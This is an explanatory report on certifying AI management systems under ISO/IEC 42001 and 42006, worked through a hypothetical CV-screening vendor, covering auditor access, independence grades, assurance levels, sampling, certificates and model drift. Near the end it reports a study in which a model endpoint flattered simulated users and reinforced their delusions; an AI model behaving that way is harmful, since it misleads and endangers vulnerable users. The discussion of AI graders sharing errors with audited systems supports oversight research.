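ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, sets a procedure in clause 8.4.2 rather than prescribing a level of access. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces that procedure in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

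Before the audit, the certification body asks the client what information about its management system auditors cannot review because it is confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data, or records on the design and effectiveness of controls. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If not, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client grants appropriate access. The two parties also agree on safeguards for protected information.

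If the CV-screening vendor withholds its source code, the certifier can probably audit it anyway, because ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how the vendor manages its AI, and records of tests and approvals can show this. If the vendor withholds those records too, the auditors cannot check whether it tests its releases, and the audit should not start.

It makes sense to settle this early, because a certifier that discovers the gap halfway through has a paying client waiting for a certificate. But the clause doesn't define "adequately", so a client that one certifier turns away could try another. Buyers may not find out that a client withheld evidence. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability and make clear that it does not authorise the client to label products, but it does not have to list withheld evidence.

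Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports on frontier AI companies list what the auditor could not examine and why. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the company.

### Secrecy and its safeguards

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from auditors. A model's weights and training data are valuable, and at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another. Detailed security documents would help an attacker. The CV-screening vendor's files contain thousands of people's work histories, which privacy law protects.

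Most of the safeguards come from other industries. Before a takeover, for example, the buyer's advisers may study confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated environment from which they cannot remove the data. These advisers take no part in decisions where knowing the files' contents would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm can also divide sensitive material among its staff so that nobody sees all of it, and can accept liability for leaks. For the CV-screening software, auditors could read applications on the vendor's own computers and take away only the counts.

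Auditors also need to keep their test material secret, because a vendor that can record the test CVs can tune its next version to them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that uses protected areas of a chip to keep each side's material from the other, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

These safeguards address most objections to giving auditors access, but they make an audit harder to check. If the evidence never leaves the vendor's building, a second auditor needs the same permission to see it. The certification agreement should therefore state who else may inspect the evidence and how long the vendor must keep it.

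### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it justifies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI.

| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can conclude | What the audit can miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | There were no glaring problems in this system | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
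| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some model internals, logs, decision records, part of the training data, interviews across departments | The company's tests and practices hold up in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The conclusion about the company is very likely true | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
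| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several teams; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. All the later dates depend on investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

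The main difference between the lower and upper levels is how far the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit can catch mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Only the weakest level was feasible in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call it an audit.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of one product can still be misleading about the company as a whole, for instance if the public version has strong safeguards but a version built for one customer does not.

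An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no such level. Few vendors of CV-screening software could afford an AAL-1 audit at these prices, but a scheme owner could apply the same idea at almost no cost by requiring each certificate to state what access the auditors had and what they accepted without checking.

### Who advises and who pays

Clause 5.2.2.1 of ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from providing the clients they certify with consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call the audit an "inspection" or "assessment". They may teach public courses with generic content and point out opportunities for improvement. An auditor can therefore tell the CV-screening vendor that nobody analyses its complaints, but can't recommend a product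 for analysing them.

The general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 add waiting periods. If a certifier has done a company's internal audits, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. The same period applies to staff who have consulted for a client.

These rules keep auditors from judging their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but it does not require anyone other than the client to pay. A fixed fee only partly removes the incentive to pass a client, because a certifier that fails many clients may lose future work.

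Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when an audit underestimates a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payer, and there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. They also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any single client. Other fields often cap a client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, which could be hard to meet in a market with only a few frontier companies.

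### Who oversees the auditors

Accreditation bodies already supervise certifiers but don't repeat their audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The proposed non-profit body would set standards with government approval, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their credentials. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries to keep it from serving the firms it supervises.

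One proposed inspection method is for a second auditor to repeat an audit with equivalent access. The same proposal calls for published figures on how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

### Grading an audit by its weakest link

An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still depend on it in other ways. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, first published in September 2026, grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3: principal (who controls the auditor), substrate (which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI), and evidence (how well the records resist tampering).

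| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor reviews its own work | Same model and tools | The audited system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the operator could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client pays | Different developer, model family and tools | Signed records that nobody can alter later without detection |
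| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | No shared learned component | Records from hardware that proves which program produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator gets 3 for principal, but the audit still gets 0 if that auditor runs the audited company's own model on the company's self-reported evidence. Access and evidence are separate questions because an auditor may have complete access to logs that someone has edited.

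The protocol is for AI agents that act with little supervision, and the paper considers a conventional audit sufficient for a program that only scores applications for a human. The protocol's questions are still useful if the certifier uses AI to check the CV-screening software. Suppose the vendor pays the certifier (2), the certifier's AI grader comes from a different developer and uses different tools (2), and the vendor could edit the logs (1). The audit gets 1, the lowest of the three grades, and a more expensive grader would not raise it. If the vendor will not reveal which model it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. ISO/IEC 42006 deals only with the first column, and a certifier paid by its client cannot get more than 2 in that column.

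The substrate column rests on evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

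n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in CV screening. They had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and coming from the same company added only about 0.02. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because a mistake in a human rating shows up as an error in both models. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, so a more accurate grader may not be more independent.

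An example shows what this could do to an audit. Suppose the software misjudges 10 per cent of CVs and so does the grader. If p is this error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, the share of CVs that both misjudge is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If their errors are independent, the grader and the software are both wrong in 1 per cent of cases, so the grader misses one in ten of the software's mistakes. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both are wrong in 4.5 per cent of cases, and the grader misses almost half of the mistakes. Kohli measured judges of sentences, so the figure for CVs could be higher or lower. To address this, the protocol has people or fixed rules repeat the most important checks and leaves the final opinion to a named human.

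Using the lowest grade as the overall grade prevents a strong score from hiding a weak one, but it discards information. In the paper's mathematical model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 detects and reports at least 51.6 per cent of every type of fault, while the minimum for an external auditor with grades of 2, 2 and 2 is 45.8 per cent. Yet the internal team's overall grade is 1 and the external auditor's is 2. The researchers chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them, so these percentages are not detection rates for real audits, but they are a good reason to publish all three grades.

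### Independence without expertise

Independence rules can exclude the people who understand the technology best. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations outside those companies employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety. An auditor with no ties to the industry and little knowledge of it may have to accept whatever the client's engineers say.

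Aviation shows how the two problems combine. The FAA, the American regulator, delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests reported undue pressure from managers. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors must be independent, and that auditors without the resources to maintain their own expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps".

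Their compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the lead auditor, who may not own shares in the company. People who recently worked there could still help with narrow technical questions, provided the auditor discloses this. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter, because clause 7.5 bans certifiers from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other firms. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, however, hiring an individual outside expert does not count as outsourcing if the expert declares any relationship with the client.

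Applying clause 8.4.2 requires this kind of expertise. When the CV-screening vendor asks to withhold its prompts, someone at the certification body must know that a single instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent can change who gets an interview.

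## Carrying out a certification audit

Besides agreeing on access, a certification body must review the CV-screening vendor's application, check the scope, calculate how many days the audit needs, audit the vendor in two stages and follow up any nonconformities. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. NABCB's April 2026 checklist reproduces the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 that govern these steps.

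According to AI Standards Hub, a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 was meant to ensure the "comparability and reproducibility of certificates", so that it would not matter which certifier a client chose. To this end, the published clauses regulate who audits, for how long and in what order, but they do not require certifiers to compare their findings on the same client.

The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is still in force. ISO confirmed it in September 2020 for another five years, which UKAS welcomed because a full revision would have required certifiers to change their procedures and retrain auditors. That period has ended, but ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a guide to the standard, still treated this edition as current in mid-2026. The fourth edition of ISO 19011, the general guide to auditing management systems, came out in May 2026 and mainly adds advice on remote audits, according to ISO's *Guidelines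 for auditing management systems* (2026). It concentrates on internal audits and audits of suppliers, and leaves the requirements for certification to ISO/IEC 17021-1.

### Application and scope

In its application, the vendor states the scope it wants and describes its sites, staff and processes. It must also disclose any outsourced work that affects conformity and name any consultant who helped with its management system. The certifier checks that it understands the request and is competent to carry it out. It can decline, but must give its reasons.

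The scope matters most to buyers, because the certificate covers nothing else. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects this. The certifier ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) recommends a scope statement that gives the client's role, activities and boundaries, and refers to the statement of applicability. The vendor's might read: "Development and provision of CV-screening software for retail employers, as AI producer and AI provider, at the Leeds office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3.1." If it read only "AI solutions", a buyer could not tell whether the certificate covered the CV-screening software.

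The vendor's risk assessment must cover what the vendor buys from others. If its software sends CVs to another company's language model, for example, the certifier must check that the assessment includes that connection. The auditors will not audit the other company, but they can ask how the vendor finds out when the model changes.

### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets mandatory rules for calculating audit time, while the worked examples in Annex B are only informative, according to the standard's contents list. The calculation starts with the client's role and the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to the standard. Four of its eight rows show the pattern.

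| People involved | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose 20 of the vendor's employees work full time on the software. Another 12, in legal, security and customer support, spend a third of their time on it, which adds the equivalent of 4 more. Contractors who label CVs work as many hours as 3 full-time employees, bringing the total to 27. The vendor both designs the software and runs it for customers, so the certifier decides that the vendor has several roles and starts from 11.5 days.

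The certifier then adjusts this figure. NSAI, Ireland's national standards and certification body, scores factors such as regulated sectors, the complexity of the AI, sensitive uses and reliance on other companies, and converts the scores into percentages. If these factors added 20 per cent, the vendor's audit would take

11.5 × 1.2 = 13.8 auditor days

or about a week and a half for two auditors. (The 20 per cent is invented.) The certifier can divide this time among its auditors but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time if it needs to evaluate how the vendor corrects a nonconformity.

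The formula depends on two judgements, which are whether to count contractors and how to class the vendor's role. If the vendor leaves out the contractors, its headcount falls to 24 and the starting figure to 9.5 days. If the certifier also classes the vendor only as an AI provider, the figure falls to 4.5 days. Two certifiers could therefore quote for audits of very different lengths, and the vendor has a financial reason to prefer the shorter one. Sensiba tells clients to count contractors, part-time staff and outside suppliers, and to document why each role is in the total. A certifier should check that list against the payroll and contracts before it accepts the headcount.

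Even the longer audit leaves little time for each requirement. Surve and colleagues found 159 obligations in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, and its Annex A has 38 controls. At eight hours a day, 13.8 days allow about 34 minutes for each obligation or control, including interviews, discussion among the auditors and writing the report. Many items take much less, such as confirming that an AI policy exists. But an auditor who wanted to rerun the vendor's bias test on 2,000 CVs would have to spend less time on other items.

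Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm an AI system can do. A company of eight people may screen more applicants than one of 150. The adjustments for sensitive uses should correct some of this, but they are percentages of a small number, so adding 20 per cent to 6.5 days gives the auditors only 1.3 extra days.

The standards leave unclear whether technical experts' time counts towards an audit's duration. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in its Annex A as relating to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". One certifier might therefore count a machine learning specialist's two days towards the total, while another adds them on top. Adding them is better, because otherwise a client whose AI is hard to understand gets less of the auditors' time.

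### Who may audit

ANSI warns that without common rules on competence, clients could get "vastly different audit outcomes depending on who conducts the audits". ISO/IEC 42006 sets these minimum criteria for auditors:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of AI-related work
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit
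- ten audit days, or three complete management system audits, in the past five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor
- continuing professional development.

The clause doesn't specify whether the AI year can be one of the four. The audit experience doesn't have to involve AI, because audits of quality or information security management also count.

Team leaders need more experience. They must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Such supervisors were rare when the standard was new, so a transition rule lets them qualify with three ISO/IEC 27001 information security audits instead. The rule applies for up to two years after the year of publication, which presumably means until the end of 2027. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes this as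 a new certification market that needs specific competence criteria.

Other knowledge can be spread across the team. Together, the auditors must understand machine learning, data quality, bias, software development and all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier sets further criteria for the client's technical area, such as language processing or image recognition, and for its business sector, so someone who has only audited systems that inspect factory parts may not qualify for the CV-screening audit.

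Whether this is enough depends on what the auditors have to judge. Suppose the vendor's file contains a test report showing 80 errors in 2,000 CVs, signed by the head of engineering. An experienced auditor of management systems will check that the report covers the version now on sale, that it was signed before the release, and that the result met the vendor's own target. These checks are useful, and many companies would fail one of them.

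The report could pass all three and still be worthless, for example if the 2,000 files are 400 CVs in five formats, or if half the applicants also appear in the training data. Someone who has tested machine learning models would probably look for such faults, but the minimum criteria do not require that experience. An auditor could have spent the year of work "related to AI systems" writing policies. The knowledge requirements list data science but not statistics or test design, and an auditor can demonstrate knowledge through qualifications and training courses.

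A certifier can fill this gap with a technical expert. But under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the expert only advises the auditors, must be accompanied by one of them and may not act as an auditor. The person who best understands the test report therefore doesn't decide whether it reveals a nonconformity. For software that makes decisions about people, it would be safer to require at least one auditor who has designed and run tests of similar models. Certifiers can set this requirement themselves, but those that do will have higher costs than their competitors.

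### Stage 1

In stage 1, the auditors check whether the vendor has designed a management system that they can audit. They obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study the vendor's organisation, risk assessment, AI policy and objectives. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* says the visit usually lasts two days and includes a discussion with top management about the direction of the business.

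Suppose the vendor's risk assessment does not mention applicants who write in Polish, although a quarter of its customers receive such applications. The auditors would report this as an area of concern that could become a nonconformity in stage 2, which gives the vendor time to correct it. If the correction takes several months, the certifier can postpone stage 2. If the management system changes substantially in the meantime, the certifier must consider repeating stage 1.

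ISO/IEC 42006 requires a written stage 1 report, which the certifier must review before going on to stage 2. As part of the review, the certifier checks that the stage 2 team has the right competence. If the auditors learn in stage 1 that the software uses a language model to summarise CVs, for instance, the certifier may need to add someone who knows how such models fail. The team leader may carry out this review, so it is not necessarily independent.

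### Stage 2

In Stage 2, auditors test whether the vendor does what its documents describe. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the length of this stage at three to nine days or more. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. If the release procedure requires a bias test, they might choose a release from March, ask for its test report and compare the report's date with the release log. They might also ask the engineer what happened when the result was close to the limit.

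Much of a software company's evidence is online, so the auditors may do some of the audit remotely. The certifier must first analyse the risks of doing so, and the audit report must state whether any of the audit was remote. Screen sharing works well for reviewing release logs. It works less well for checking whether support staff know what to do with a complaint, because a manager can choose who joins the call.

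ISO/IEC 42006 gives auditors three objectives: to determine whether the management system is effective, to ensure that the client has identified the controls its risks require, and to determine that the client has achieved its objectives. The last fits poorly with ISO/IEC 42001, under which a client can miss a target and still conform if it responds properly. One certifier might refuse a certificate over the missed target while another might accept the response, and the clause does not settle which is right.

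The auditors also consider whether the management system can ensure that the vendor meets its legal duties. But a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors might confirm that someone at the vendor tracks changes to the EU AI Act and acts on them, without checking whether the software complies.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors cannot read every record. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no sample size. At the closing meeting, the team leader must tell the client that the evidence came from a sample and therefore involves uncertainty. The audit report must include a similar disclaimer.

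The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the vendor made 60 releases last year and skipped the bias test for 6 of them. The auditors pick 8 releases at random. The chance that they pick none of the 6 is

C(54, 8) / C(60, 8) = 0.41

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k releases from n. Four audits in ten would therefore find a perfect record. To reduce this risk to below 5 per cent, the auditors would need to check 23 of the 60 releases, which would take up a good part of the audit.

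Two competent certifiers can disagree about an unchanged company because they sample different records. A scheme could reduce this problem by setting minimum samples for the most important records, such as test reports and complaints. Auditors will find more problems by picking releases made just before a holiday or a sales deadline than by picking at random, but they can then no longer calculate what they might have missed. Whatever the method, auditors should choose the records themselves, because a client that chooses them can leave out the bad ones.

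The disclaimer appears in the audit report, but the certifier does not have to repeat it on the certificate. A buyer who sees only the certificate may never learn that the auditors looked at 8 of the 60 releases.

### Nonconformities and the decision

The auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it. They may not record it as an opportunity for improvement instead, or suggest its cause or a solution. They must also record any disagreement with the vendor that they cannot resolve.

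A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. If 2 of the 8 sampled releases lack a signature but have complete test reports, the auditors will probably record a minor nonconformity. If nobody has ever run the bias test that the vendor's own risk assessment requires, the nonconformity is major.

The vendor has to analyse the cause, correct the fault and take corrective action to stop it happening again. Running the missing bias test is a correction, while changing the release software so that nobody can publish a version without a test report is a corrective action.

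For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the vendor has carried out these steps before issuing a certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the vendor's plan. A certified company may therefore still have known faults, and the certificate does not have to list them.

The grade matters a great deal to the client, and it depends on the auditor's judgement. If 2 of the 8 releases had no bias test, one auditor might call this a lapse and another might conclude that the vendor does not control its releases. The vendor would get its certificate on the basis of a plan to fix the problem under the first grade, but would have to wait under the second. A certifier could make grades more consistent by publishing examples of each.

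The auditors recommend whether to certify but do not make the decision. Reviewers who took no part in the audit examine the report, the evidence on nonconformities and the recommendation. They must meet the same education, work and training criteria as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision may have only general knowledge if someone else has done the technical review. If the vendor appeals against a refusal, a third group that took no part in the audit or the decision handles the appeal.

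This separation makes it harder for an auditor to favour a client. It protects less well against oversights, because the reviewers work mainly from what the auditors wrote down. They can notice that the report has nothing on complaints, but not that the auditors happened to pick the 8 releases with bias tests.

### Reading a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 together specify what the certificate must contain. ISO/IEC 42006 includes a template, but certifiers do not have to use it, so layouts vary. The table shows what the CV-screening vendor's certificate might look like. The accreditation symbol is the only optional entry.

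| Entry | Example | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Client and sites | The vendor, Leeds | Whether the people who build the software work there |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | That it is not a certificate for quality or information security |
| Scope | Development and provision of CV-screening software for retail employers, as AI producer and AI provider | Whether it includes the product on offer |
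| Statement of applicability | Version 3.1 | Which controls that version excludes, and why |
| Dates | 3 August 2026 to 2 August 2029 | Whether the certificate is still valid |
| Identification code | AIMS-0417 | Whether the certifier recognises it |
| Certifier | Name, address, mark and signature | Whether the firm is independent of the vendor |
| Accreditation symbol | UKAS | Whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |
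| Notice | This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | Whether the vendor's advertising respects it |

The client's role appears in the example because the vendor followed ISOQAR's advice. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier's audit programme to identify the role, but does not list it among the certificate's contents. If the certificate left out the role, a supermarket chain could not tell whether the auditors had examined how the vendor develops AI or only how its office staff use a purchased chatbot.

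The statement of applicability is the most useful document that the certificate refers to. The certificate gives only its version number, so the buyer has to ask the vendor for the document to see which controls it covers. If the vendor refuses, the buyer is relying on a list of controls it has not seen. The certifier must confirm a certificate's status, scope and standard to anyone who asks, although it can limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

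Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, shows how this works for a large AI developer. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name the standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and the certifier, Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the American accreditation body ANAB. They refer customers to the certificate for a list of the products and services it covers. A company building a CV-screening tool on AWS should check that the service it uses is on the list. If it is, the certificate supports a claim about how AWS manages that service, but it does not cover the company's tool.

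AWS describes the certificate as validation that it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" from AI. This wording is reasonably careful because AWS refers to management and does not promise that any model is accurate or fair.

### How certificates mislead

A narrow scope can make a genuine certificate misleading. The vendor might obtain certification for only the small team that runs its internal help desk chatbot, then put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" at the top of its website, next to a picture of the CV-screening software. The rule that the scope must include all significant processes and risks protects buyers only within the boundary the client has drawn. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients from implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, but enforcement depends on someone noticing and complaining.

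The issuer may also lack accreditation. SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Trustworthy Certification in the Age of AI* (2025) lists the company's first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its first accredited one separately, so SGS must have issued at least one without accreditation. This does not show that the audit was careless, since a new standard creates demand before accreditation bodies have had time to assess certifiers. A large certifier may use the same procedures before and after accreditation, but the buyer has only the certifier's own assurance that it does.

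Several large certifiers now offer accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB has accredited Schellman, the Italian body Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas, and NABCB uses its checklist in its application process for certifiers in this field. Buyers therefore have less reason to accept an unaccredited certificate than they did when the standard was new. They should check that the accreditation body's records name ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may be accredited for information security but not for AI.

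An ISO/IEC 42001 audit certifies the vendor's management system. The most tempting misuse of the certificate is to claim that a product is certified, as in "Our CV-screening software is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." This is wrong even if the certificate's scope includes the software. The vendor may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests that the product conforms. The vendor may state in accompanying information that it has a certified management system, provided the statement identifies the vendor, the type of system, the standard and the certifier.

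These rules date from before most software was sold online. They define packaging as something a customer can remove without damaging the product, which is easy to apply to a box but not to a login page. A mark on the screen where recruiters read applicants' scores would surely look like a claim about the scores, while a sentence with the four required details on the vendor's "About us" page would not.

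The certifier must act against misleading claims. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the misuse or go to court. However, the client pays the certifier, and a certifier with thousands of clients will not read all their advertising. A supermarket chain that sees "certified fair hiring AI" in a brochure can send the brochure to the certifier and ask which requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 the word "fair" refers to. The certifier must have a process for handling complaints.

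## Keeping an audit result valid when the system changes

The CV-screening vendor's certificate runs from August 2026 to August 2029. If the vendor keeps releasing 60 versions a year, it will release about 180 before the certificate expires. The language model inside the software will change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies update their models many times a year, often without announcing it. Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that can make earlier test results wrong.

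### The certificate cycle

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system certificate normally follows a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and there must be a surveillance audit in every calendar year except recertification years. Audits of the vendor in January 2027 and July 2028 would satisfy these rules, even though they are 18 months, or about 90 releases, apart.

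A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system, but it must cover internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives, operational control, use of the certification mark and "any changes", according to the clauses that NABCB reproduces. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI and to report significant changes since the last audit. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without the independent decision that was required to issue it.

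Between audits, the certifier relies mainly on the client to report changes. Under clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the contract must oblige the client to report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. Examples in the clause include changes to ownership or legal status, key managers or technical staff, address and sites, and the scope of operations, as well as major changes to the management system and its processes.

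A change of AI model is not among the examples, although the vendor would have to report the departure of its chief engineer. The list is not exhaustive, so a certifier could argue that replacing the language model that reads the CVs is a major change to the vendor's processes. The vendor could reply that its management system has not changed, because it chose and tested the new model under the same procedures as the old one. It therefore might not have to report the new model.

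A certifier can close this gap by naming model changes in its contract. It may also audit a client at short notice or unannounced in response to a change, but only if it learns about the change.

### What can change without the customer's knowledge

The supermarket chain sees a login page and a score. Much of what produces the score can change while the page looks the same.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Possible change |
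|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer or host | The host compresses the model to run it more cheaply |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The vendor or the model's provider | An engineer adds "prefer recent experience" |
| Tools | The vendor or its suppliers | A new PDF converter drops the second column of a CV |
| Retrieved documents | The vendor or the chain's head office | A job description asks for the wrong licence |
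| Safety filters | The model's provider | A stricter filter blocks CVs that mention a conviction |
| Users and applicants | Nobody in particular | More applicants write in Polish |

In ordinary software, a new version of a component gets a new number, and the customer can test it before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of hosted language models, by contrast, update weights, safety policies and the computers that run the model without changing the endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends its requests. Another possible change, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

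Sometimes the provider's management has not approved the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that in hiring, too, adding a few lines to a prompt can change who gets an interview.

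The last row of the table needs no change to the software at all. Suppose the software misjudges 12 per cent of Polish CVs and 3 per cent of English ones. If a tenth of applicants write in Polish, the overall error rate is

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.9 per cent

and the software meets a limit of 5 per cent. If the chain opens shops in areas where three applicants in ten write in Polish, the rate rises to 5.7 per cent and the same software breaks the limit. Keeping the software unchanged would not prevent this, and rerunning the original test would not reveal it.

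### How often behaviour has changed

In the best-known early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, partly because the June version followed instructions to reason step by step less often. GPT-3.5, an older model, got much better at the task over the same period. As Chauvin and colleagues note, these were openly different versions, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour rather than how often providers make secret updates.

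Kirgis and colleagues compared two tests of the same endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, run in August and October 2025. In each test, an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In August, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October, this had reversed, with about ten times as much positive behaviour as negative.

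Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark run. But the endpoint for the older GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, so a difference in the test set-up is a less likely explanation. The word "latest" in the endpoint's name also indicates that the model behind it may change. A vendor that builds on such an endpoint effectively accepts unannounced updates.

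The same study gives auditors a reason to retest through the interface that customers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website.

The most systematic evidence comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 a year for each endpoint. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one change in a year and a 92 per cent chance over a three-year certificate:

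1 − e^(−0.86) = 0.58

1 − e^(−3 × 0.86) = 0.92

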